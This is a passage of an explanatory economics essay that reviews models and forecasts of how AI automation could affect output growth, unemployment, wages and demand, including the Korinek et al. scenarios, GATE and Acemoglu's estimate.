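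Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Remaining limits such as energy would then have little to do with human labor.

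The disagreement is mainly about when general-purpose robots will arrive. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because they showed promise more than 20 years ago, in a 2005 race organized by the US military's research agency. The counterargument is that those cars relied on specialized systems, while newer AI can transfer what it learns from one task to another. Directed innovation is a good reason to expect faster progress than in the slow simulation, but a weaker reason to expect the last few tasks to be automated quickly, because high prices attract inventors to problems that may still be hard to solve.

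### If AI could do everything except be there

Software may take over computer work well before robots can do physical work. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, Matthew Barnett estimates what would happen if AI did everything that people can do from home with a computer. Barnett had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. But the top five tasks can all be done remotely in only about 13 percent of occupations.

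Barnett then puts remote and on-site work into a CES formula, multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, and assumes that about half of the displaced people switch to on-site tasks. US output roughly doubles if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which Barnett considers pessimistic, and rises more than tenfold if it is 10. Spread over a decade, the first gain amounts to about 7 percent growth a year and the second to more than 25 percent.

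At the low elasticity, the result depends heavily on how many displaced people change jobs. Unlimited remote work would raise output by 52 percent if none of them switched, 91 percent if half did and 130 percent if all did. At an elasticity of 10, switching adds less than 1 percent to output because remote work can replace most on-site work. The high-elasticity case therefore doesn't test whether idle people could do what AI cannot.

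The main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers moved to remote work, yet output fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because some people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to the data gives an elasticity of 12.9, although Barnett warns against taking the exact number seriously.

But the people who went home were the ones whose work was easiest to do there. Suppose that in the two-task economy the first task is paperwork, which 34 people do from home and 16 in an office, and the second is building houses. Nobody can build a house from home, so unlimited remote work would only double output, or quadruple it if all 50 became builders. Yet when a pandemic sends the 16 office workers home, output stays at 50, which makes remote work look like an almost perfect substitute for on-site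 work. Government payments also supported spending in 2020, so the fall in output is a poor measure of what the lost on-site work was worth.

Barnett considers that many people may already have had jobs they could do remotely, and replies that the gains would still be very large because AI could then take over more work. The gains in the example are very large, but at twofold to fourfold they fall far short of a more than tenfold gain. The elasticity can also fall as remote work multiplies. A company that sells online courses may need hardly any on-site work today, but with a thousand times as many courses it would need many technicians and power stations.

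Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which suggests a value near 4 after correcting for selective publication. That is a doubtful guide to AI, because people with different schooling can do some of each other's tasks. A graduate can drive a taxi, for example, which an AI without a vehicle cannot do. Barnett's lower figure of 0.5 is a guess based on studies of how readily people replace food with other goods, and the true value could be lower. If it were 0.3 and half the displaced people switched to tasks AI cannot do, unlimited remote work would raise output by 50 percent.

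### How easily do people change jobs?

Barnett assumed that half would switch, and Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulations that everyone does. The best evidence comes from people who lost work for other reasons. Import competition is a useful comparison because it also replaces workers with a cheaper source of the same product. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak reviewed the research on trade and workers in an article whose abstract appears in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. They conclude that trade affects industries, regions and occupations very differently, which implies important obstacles to moving between them, and that the effects develop slowly. If people could change jobs easily, those who lost work would spread out and the differences would soon fade.

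Moving is also expensive for the worker. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers who left struggling American firms suffered lasting earnings losses of about 25 percent a year. Christopher Huckfeldt found in 2022 that the losses fall mainly on people who end up in lower-skilled occupations. Some of their skills were of no use to the new employer, so they may also have produced less. A displaced accountant who becomes a care worker is working again, but at first adds less than an experienced care worker.

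How quickly workers change tasks can determine whether a weak link slows growth for a few years or for a generation. In the two-task economy, suppose AI has just made the first task free and five of the 50 displaced workers move to the second each year. Output rises from 100 to 200 over ten years, so retraining alone adds an average of 7 percent a year. If only one worker moves each year, the same gain takes 50 years and growth averages 1.4 percent a year.

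AI would also make people who are idle today more valuable, if they could do the remaining work. Nearly all idle US labor amounts to about 8 percent of employment. In the two-task economy, eight extra people split evenly between the tasks add 4 units before AI arrives. After AI makes the first task free, they add 16 units by all joining the second.

Whether idle workers could do the remaining tasks depends on what those tasks require. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but employment and pay moved in opposite directions because the effects depend on which tasks an occupation loses as well as how many. If AI removes the simple parts of a job, the rest needs more expertise and fewer people qualify for it. If AI removes the expert parts, more people can do the rest, but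 the work pays less. Rewiring a building takes years of training, while sitting with a dementia patient takes less, so displaced workers and today's unemployed could take on some bottleneck tasks much sooner than others.

Workers also need a reason to move. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers, but only if the machines vastly outperform them. Suppose AI supplies just 55 free units of the first task. The 100 workers then do best to split up so that each task has 77.5 units, and one more worker is worth half a unit, the same as before AI. If AI's supply is unlimited, one more worker on the second task is worth 2 units, and employers competing for that worker would offer up to four times the old wage.

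### Work that people keep because there are plenty of them

So far, people have kept the tasks that AI cannot do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy in which AI can do every task, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, design and the arts may be supplementary, since people would value more of them but could grow richer without that increase.

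In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all of the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If only people did some of it, the amount they did would stay fixed while everything else grew, and using some computing power on that work would raise output more than using it elsewhere. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves because so many of them are available to do it that one more hour of their work is worth less than the computing power needed to replace it, not because AI is bad at it.

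Suppose an AI receptionist costs a hotel $30 an hour, and there are so many human receptionists that another hour of their time is worth $20. The hotel keeps the people. If half of them left and another hour of their time became worth $35, the hotel would install the AI. This resembles the conjecture about Indian doormen and automatic doors, except that here the surplus of workers doesn't slow the economy, because growth does not depend on their work. Many people would work as receptionists even though receptionists were not the bottleneck and AI could do their job.

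Once AI does all bottleneck work, the contributions of people and computing power add together instead of multiplying. If computing power does 100 times as much work as the whole human workforce, output falls by only about 1 percent when everyone stops working. In the two-task economy, by contrast, output would fall to zero if nobody did the second task. Idle workers therefore reduce output a lot while some bottlenecks still need people, but only a little afterward.

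Growth then depends on computing power. If AI does research too, output grows faster than computing power, because better methods make each chip more productive. With the ratio of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, computing power would have to grow by about 23 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent. Growth does not become infinite in this model because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let higher output pay for more computing power.

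Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. In the meantime, the effect on workers depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least of it, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and AI gains abilities one at a time, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and employment in it drops at once. In the model, displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. But given how slowly people have adjusted to competition from imports, many would probably be idle for a time, even while other tasks were short of workers.

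## Can output grow fast while AI itself puts people out of work?

Growth models usually assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and modeled how slow job searches would affect the United States by 2030. In their most extreme scenario, output grows by 15 percent a year while unemployment reaches almost 12 percent. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Charles Jones, one of its five authors, also developed the semi-endogenous growth models.

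### A boom with 12 percent unemployment

The model divides workers into two groups. The first group, 62 percent of American workers, has cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). The second includes everyone else, from cooks to electricians. AI affects only cognitive tasks, where it either helps a worker or does the task alone. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

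Korinek and colleagues define three scenarios by choosing how far AI gets by 2030. They attach no probabilities to them.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
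| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 percent of human work (40 percent of 30 percent). The savings on that work raise total factor productivity by about 3 percent, but output rises by 8.3 percent because firms also add machines and chips. In every scenario, the extra capital contributes more to output than the extra productivity.

Unemployment comes from two delays, one in pay and one in job search.

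1. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage.
2. A large enough pay cut would keep everyone employed, but pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year.
3. Firms therefore leave vacated jobs unfilled, and lay people off if that does not shrink their staff fast enough.
4. Higher output meanwhile raises demand for electricians and cooks. Each month, their employers advertise jobs for between a tenth and a half of the extra workers they want, depending on the scenario.
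5. Displaced cognitive workers apply for these jobs at a disadvantage. In normal times, an hour of their search in the other group counts for 17 percent of an hour by someone who already belongs to it. Korinek and colleagues chose this figure so that one job finder in seven changes groups, as in US survey data. They lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

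| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
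| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would be without AI, because workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60). Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of output, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would offset cognitive workers' losses.

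Okun's law, which would pair an 8-point rise in unemployment with a 16 percent loss of output, describes recessions, when machines are idle along with people. In this model people lose work because machines do more of it, so high unemployment is a poor guide to how fast the economy is growing.

### What idleness costs, and what capital costs

Korinek and colleagues tested how much the extreme scenario depends on wages adjusting slowly. In the first column below, wages for cognitive work fall at once to the level that keeps everyone employed.

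| Share of the pay gap still open after a year | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

Raising unemployment from 3.1 to 11.9 percent lowers output by only about 3 percent. AI has already taken over so much cognitive work that employers would hire all the remaining cognitive workers only at 42 percent less pay. With flexible wages, pay outside the cognitive occupations is 70 percent higher than without AI, so a worker who moved from cognitive to other work would produce almost three times as much. Output grows quickly despite a surplus of office workers and a shortage of electricians.

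The supply of capital matters more. In the main results, the capital stock rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital.

| Rise in capital when its rental price rises 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Output, substantial scenario | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
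| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |

When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and workers' pay can fall even though output rises. In one scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider possible, AI spreads widely but saves little on each task. Output rises by 7 percent, but protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

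In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so people would have to build additional capital worth nearly two years of output in about three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues concede that their assumption implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but they argue that most of the new capital is computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two and finance on world markets. Power plants and buildings take longer, so the 21 percent figure seems a better guide to the extreme scenario than the 32 percent one.

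Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic about growth. It leaves out robots, and its AI speeds up research so little that the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. It also has no loop in which discoveries automate further tasks, so it cannot produce explosive growth. Anthropic's web page for the paper, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. More than one thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

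### A model in which AI learns from the people it replaces

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, find a similar combination of high output and high unemployment through a different mechanism. In their model, AI learns from the workers who use it. Its capability grows in proportion to the number of people in work and decays as errors appear. Better AI makes each worker more productive, but it also gives employers more chances to replace workers. When such a chance arises, the employer renegotiates the worker's pay and replaces the worker if no wage suits both.

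As employers replace people with AI, it has fewer workers to learn from, and its capability stops growing when learning only just offsets decay. Wang and Wong set the learning rate at 0.632 a year and the decay rate at 0.462, so growth in capability stops when 0.462/0.632, or 73 percent, of the workforce is employed. Employment starts at 95 percent, so it falls by 23 percent, while output per worker ends up 366 percent higher.

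About half of the job losses come in the first five years, during which output per worker rises by 49 percent. Unemployment is then 16.5 percent, yet the people still in work produce about 31 percent more than the whole workforce did before. These numbers resemble those in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but the agreement only weakly supports either model because the 23 percent figure is fragile.

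Wang and Wong calculated the learning rate from a typical setting in neural-network training software and a survey estimate that 30 percent of workers use AI on the job. The survey's range was 20 to 40 percent. By the same formula, employment would fall by 8 percent if the share were 25 percent and by 42 percent if it were 40 percent. At 20 percent, AI's capability would decay faster than it grew. Employers would replace some workers at first, but those job losses would fade as AI's capability shrank toward zero.

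One of their checks also fails. Output in the model grows by about 7 percent a year over the first ten years, so output per worker roughly doubles. They say this matches a forecast by economists at Goldman Sachs, but that forecast was for a total gain of 7 percent in world output over a decade.

The model raises the possibility that putting people out of work could slow AI's progress. If AI improves mainly by learning from employees, replacing them removes its source of improvement. Wang and Wong find that when employers have nearly all the bargaining power, the same economy could follow a second path, in which firms keep their workers and AI's capability grows without limit. Which path it takes depends on what employers expect. Job losses would not limit AI in this way if developers could improve their systems without learning from people at work, for instance by having AI do the research.

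### Who would buy the output?

Neither model allows for a shortage of customers. Korinek and colleagues state that theirs cannot generate a feedback loop in which job losses reduce spending, which leads to more job losses. The demand objection to fast AI-driven growth is that if AI takes away the wages people spend, firms may be unable to sell what AI lets them make.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates the objection with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend everything they earn. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to picking coconuts, fish become cheaper and output rises. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so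 they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

Imas also gives a numerical example of a less extreme economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents. Together they also spend a baseline of 38 units, regardless of income.

1. With a labor share of 60 percent, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar on average (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2).
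2. Output has to equal spending, so it is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.
3. AI cuts the labor share to 5 percent, and people now spend 23.5 cents of each extra dollar.
4. Lower prices raise baseline spending to 40 units, but output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or 52.

A labor share of 5 percent is far below any in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. In their extreme scenario the share is 45 percent, and the same arithmetic gives output of about 83. To sell 32 percent more than before, the economy would need baseline spending of about 64 units instead of 38. But this version of Imas's model leaves out investment, which is the most likely source of the missing demand.

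*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, includes investment in its model and still finds a slump. Workers in the model spend all their wages, while owners of capital save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. AI lets firms automate more tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and increases what the economy could produce by 10 percent. The central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged.

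1. Output starts at 100. Workers receive 60 units and spend them all.
2. Owners' consumption and firms' investment have to buy the other 40 units.
3. Both depend on how much capital earns. At an unchanged interest rate, 40 units is the only level of capital income at which this spending buys exactly what workers do not.
4. Capital now receives 43 percent of output. For 43 percent of output to equal 40 units, output has to fall to 93.

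Output therefore falls by 7 percent when it could have risen by 10, and the model's equations imply that employment settles about 13 percent lower. Each firm gains by automating but ignores the effect on other firms' customers. Sales can fall even at firms that automate, which Fornaro and Wolf call a paradox of productivity. With the extreme scenario's 55 percent capital share, their formula implies a 27 percent fall in output. That calculation assumes the central bank never reacts, so it shows the size of the problem for policymakers and is not a forecast.

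### What could fill the gap

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the same automation that can cause a slump produces a boom, led at first by investment, when the central bank acts to keep everyone employed.

But the central bank faces two difficulties. First, automation reduces firms' demand for labor, so keeping everyone employed initially requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the bank has to tolerate some inflation to bring real wages down. Second, once the investment boom ends, weak consumption pushes the interest rate needed for full employment below its old level. If rates were already low, the bank may be unable to cut them far enough, because it cannot push them much below zero.

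Governments could help by subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which lowers firms' costs and gives workers more to spend. Fornaro and Wolf find that a subsidy reduces inflation early on and limits the slump later, though it crowds out some investment while everyone is employed. Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's Permanent Fund, with shares that people cannot sell.

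The extreme scenario requires additional capital worth nearly two years of output, built in three and a half years. That means extra spending of more than half of annual output each year, while lost wages would reduce demand by much less. The more likely problem in those years is too much demand for builders, electricity and chips, though some of the spending would go to chipmakers abroad. A shortage of customers becomes a risk later, when building slows but capital's higher share of income remains. The interest rate in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation follows this pattern, rising at first and later falling below its starting level.

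Imas thinks AI will probably not make the economy shrink. For that to happen, labor's share would have to fall a long way, owners would have to run out of things to want, and governments would have to do nothing. People with money have usually found new things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Imas still expects weak demand to hold growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

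*Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues, which Imas summarizes, models the opposite problem, too little saving. Young workers save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. When software starts to last longer, programmers' pay rises at first, but then most of them are no longer needed. Wages and saving fall, and the stock of machines shrinks by 65 percent. National income rises by 7.8 percent and later drops to 4.2 percent below its starting point. If people save a much larger share of their wages, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

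AI could leave an economy with too much saving or too little, so its effect on demand depends mainly on who owns the capital and what they do with the income. The growth models leave out the risk of weak demand, but governments can do more about that than about a shortage of workers.

### Does full employment itself raise productivity?

Mason's *Thank Full Employment, Not AI, for Rising Productivity* argues that rising wages can lead to productivity growth, and that economists often get this order backwards. When workers are scarce and wages rise, firms have a reason to adopt labor-saving methods, and more productive firms outbid the others for staff. Mason draws on the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that wages rose before productivity did in both the 1920s and the 1990s. Electric motors had existed for decades before factories adopted them widely in the 1920s. Barcode scanners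 had also long been available, but shops adopted them widely only when staff became hard to find.

Mason's other main evidence comes from the years after the 2007–2009 recession. In 2017, US output was 10 percent below what forecasters had expected before the recession. Employment had grown by the 6 percent that the Congressional Budget Office had predicted, so the whole shortfall was in output per worker. Mason reasons that if weak demand held productivity down for a decade, strong demand should raise it.

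This evidence is suggestive at best, because causation can also run from productivity to demand. If new technology had slowed during the recession by coincidence, the figures would look the same. Wright also concedes that rising wages in the 1970s led mainly to inflation. But the mechanism fits what happened after the bracero program ended, when tomato growers adopted mechanical harvesters within a few years.

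If Mason is right, unemployment caused by AI would weaken employers' incentive to adopt more AI, because they would have plenty of cheap applicants. That could slow a boom like the one in the extreme scenario. The effect should be small where AI costs a fraction of a worker's pay, as it does in debugging, because employers have reason to switch even without a labor shortage.

### What the US figures for 2025 and 2026 can show

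We cannot tell from current data which of the three scenarios is coming. Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same mid-2026 readings, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

Those readings limit how much AI can have done so far. By their estimate, about 14 percent of human work was within AI's reach and people used AI for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. A gain of 35 to 57 percent on that much work raises total factor productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent over about two years. Korinek and colleagues call their measure of AI's reach conservative. But if measured productivity growth in 2025 or 2026 was a percentage point faster than before, AI can explain most of the increase only if people were already using it for several times as much work. Spending on data centers could also add to productivity growth, since it gives the economy more equipment.

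According to Mason's column, US output per hour grew by 2.6 percent in 2023, faster than in any year between 2010 and the pandemic, even though few firms had adopted generative AI by then. So a year of fast productivity growth is not by itself evidence of AI's effect. Statisticians also calculate productivity from separate figures for spending, prices and employment, and an error of 1 percent in hours worked changes that year's productivity growth by a percentage point.

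Mason's explanation fits 2026 less well than 2023. Hourly wages rose more slowly than prices over the year to November, so labor became slightly cheaper for the average employer. If productivity keeps growing quickly while real wages fall, it becomes less plausible that a shortage of workers is driving the growth and more plausible that AI is.

Slow job growth is weak evidence that AI is putting people out of work, because the labor force is hardly growing. Berger's estimate of labor force growth implies that about 27,000 new jobs a month are enough to keep the unemployment rate steady, so even 50,000 a month would lower it. The rate fell in November even though employers cut jobs, and it remains well below average for adults with a bachelor's degree, who hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI.

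The stronger signs of displacement concern people employers never hired. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Wang and Wong, who cite the result, note that it accounts for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at one company cannot explain it. But a relative decline does not measure how many jobs the economy lost, since employers may have hired other people instead.

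The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs.

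Displacement would look like this at first in the model of Korinek and colleagues, where firms leave vacated jobs unfilled before they dismiss anyone. About 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month, so firms could shrink this workforce by about 7 percent a year without layoffs. The shortfall equals about 1.5 percent of cognitive employment, which is three times the loss predicted by 2030 in the modest scenario and more than a third of the loss in the substantial one.

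But the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, and by late 2025 only 18 percent of American firms used AI. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply in the year before April 2023, which would have reduced hiring with or without AI. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The Burning Glass researchers describe AI as a possible cause. AI could explain some of the missing hires, most plausibly the recent ones, but probably not all 1.5 million.

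## Which AI growth forecasts does the objection weaken?

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than 400. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen forecasts of how much AI would add to the usual yearly growth rate. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points a year, and the highest, from Epoch AI's GATE model, is 30. Ten of the fourteen are at most 1.5 points, two are between 2.5 and 3, and the other two are 18 and 30.

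The two highest forecasts treat AI as labor that investment can multiply. Most of the low ones estimate how much AI saves on work that people already do. A third kind, nearly absent from Cunningham's list, relies on AI speeding up research. Idle labor affects each kind differently, but few forecasters examine it. Cunningham notes that five of the fourteen forecasts, including GATE, do not discuss employment.

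### Forecasts that multiply workers

In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, investment buys AI workers along with machines, and every AI worker has something useful to do. *GATE* has the same engine but lets AI learn tasks gradually. Its production function replaces the number of workers with T, the total work that people and AI do:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is machines and buildings, F is whatever investment cannot expand, such as land, and A is technology outside AI, which stays constant. T combines many tasks:

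T = [average of (T_i)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of work on task i. For tasks that AI cannot do, it is the number of people doing them. For the rest, it is the number of people plus the number of digital workers, which is the computing power devoted to the task divided by the computing power needed to produce one worker's output. The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, so the tasks are complements.

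Growth then feeds on itself.

1. People invest part of output in chips and in research on better hardware and software.
2. Developers use some of the computing power to train larger AI systems, which can do more tasks. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same share of tasks. If full automation needs 100,000 times as much as the first noticeable effects do, each tenfold increase adds about a fifth.
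3. The remaining computing power runs digital workers.
4. Output rises, and people invest part of the increase.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of them.

In *GATE*, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks at once by default. Users can instead limit each person to one task permanently, but there is no setting in between, and the paper acknowledges that the model leaves out retraining and job search. Potlogea and Ho ran a more cautious simulation with no movement between tasks, doubtful investors and AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

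That simulation changes three things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of idleness. The weak-links formula from the two-task economy gives a rough estimate of that effect. Suppose AI takes over 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year and does unlimited amounts of them, while investment in machines keeps pace. At *GATE*'s elasticity, output grows by 20 percent a year if all the displaced workers move to other tasks and by 12 percent if none do. Idleness removes two fifths of the growth, but the remaining growth would still be faster than China's during its boom.

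The speed of automation matters more. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year between 1950 and 2023. The same formula gives only 4.4 percent growth at that speed, even if everyone moves.

Adding today's idle workers to *GATE* would raise output by at most 8 percent, or about five months of growth at 20 percent a year.

The obstacles that keep people idle are a more serious problem for the model. *GATE* has no firms, wages or customers. A single imaginary planner divides people, chips and output among their uses to maximize consumption over time, so no digital worker can lack a job or a buyer for its work. The planner invests far more than real investors do. In the default simulation, the best AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and the cautious assumptions about investors and developers lower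 it only to about 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. They suggest that investors may be spending too little, or that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

The model's dates are therefore much less credible than its mechanism. In its default path, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. According to Cunningham, lead author Ege Erdil has said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

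The number of AI workers also limits near-term growth. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates seven million, or about one for every 500 employed people worldwide. Epoch AI concludes that with 2025 chips, even AI that could fully replace people would be too scarce to cause explosive growth.

The other very high forecast in Cunningham's list comes from a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In it, growth reaches about 18 percent a year if AI can do all work within 20 years. Everyone keeps a job, but only because wages fall by about 85 percent. If wages could not fall that far, many people would be out of work, but this would reduce output only slightly once AI did nearly everything, as in Restrepo's model.

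### Forecasts that add up savings

The low forecasts start from existing work and ask how much cheaper AI makes it. Many use a version of this formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × share of labor cost saved × labor share

It relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small cost saving on one task raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that task's share of costs. In 2024 Acemoglu used the formula, and so did the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

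| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labor share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

For every $1,000 of output, Acemoglu's inputs work like this.

1. Workers receive $535.
2. AI can do 20 percent of their work, which costs $107.
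3. Using AI pays for 23 percent of that work, which costs $24.60.
4. AI saves 27 percent of that cost, or $6.60, which is 0.66 percent of output.

With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the four amounts are $570, $342, $171 and $68. Their result is ten times as large because the differences between the inputs multiply, even though no single input is more than three times as large.

Acemoglu's estimates of what AI can do, and where using it is profitable, come from studies published in 2023 and 2024. The original paper estimated the gain at 0.71 percent at most, or 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks that AI finds hard to learn. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) explains that Acemoglu's hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire, lack a clear measure of success. Korinek instead sees difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI becoming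 able to do progressively harder tasks.

The 27 percent saving now looks low for some work. In Epoch AI's debugging example, GPT-5 cuts the cost by at least 80 percent. But raising the saving to 90 percent on all of Acemoglu's automated tasks increases the gain only to 2.2 percent, because those tasks are less than 5 percent of the total. The forecast depends mainly on how much work AI can do and how many firms use it. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies, and found that a boost like the one from computers would add 0.8 percentage points a year and one like electricity's would add 1.3.

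This formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever its inputs. Even if AI did every task for free, the result would be a one-time gain equal to the labor share, between 50 and 60 percent. The formula counts savings on today's amount of work and omits any gain from doing a hundred times as much. It is also an approximation for small changes, so its upper limit is not evidence about what very capable AI could do.

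Today's unemployment hardly affects these forecasts, because their inputs are percentages that would be much the same with 8 percent more workers. But the formula counts each hour that AI saves as a gain equal to the wage for that hour, which is correct only if the person who used to work that hour finds equally productive work elsewhere.

Suppose AI makes workers faster, so that firms need fewer of them. With Acemoglu's inputs, this frees 1.2 percent of all labor (20 percent × 23 percent × 27 percent), and with Aghion and Bunel's, 12 percent. If all the freed workers find equally good work, output rises by the forecast amounts. If half of them do, it rises by half as much, and if none do, it does not rise. Measured productivity would still rise by 0.66 or 6.8 percent in that last case, because the economy would make the same output with fewer people.

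The loss is larger if AI replaces workers completely and costs almost as much as they did. With Acemoglu's inputs, AI replaces workers in 4.6 percent of all work, at 73 percent of the old labor cost. The chips and electricity it needs could have served other purposes, so output falls unless at least 73 percent of the displaced workers find equally productive jobs. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI replaces workers in 30 percent of all work, and at least 60 percent of them must find such jobs. If none did, output would fall by about 2 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

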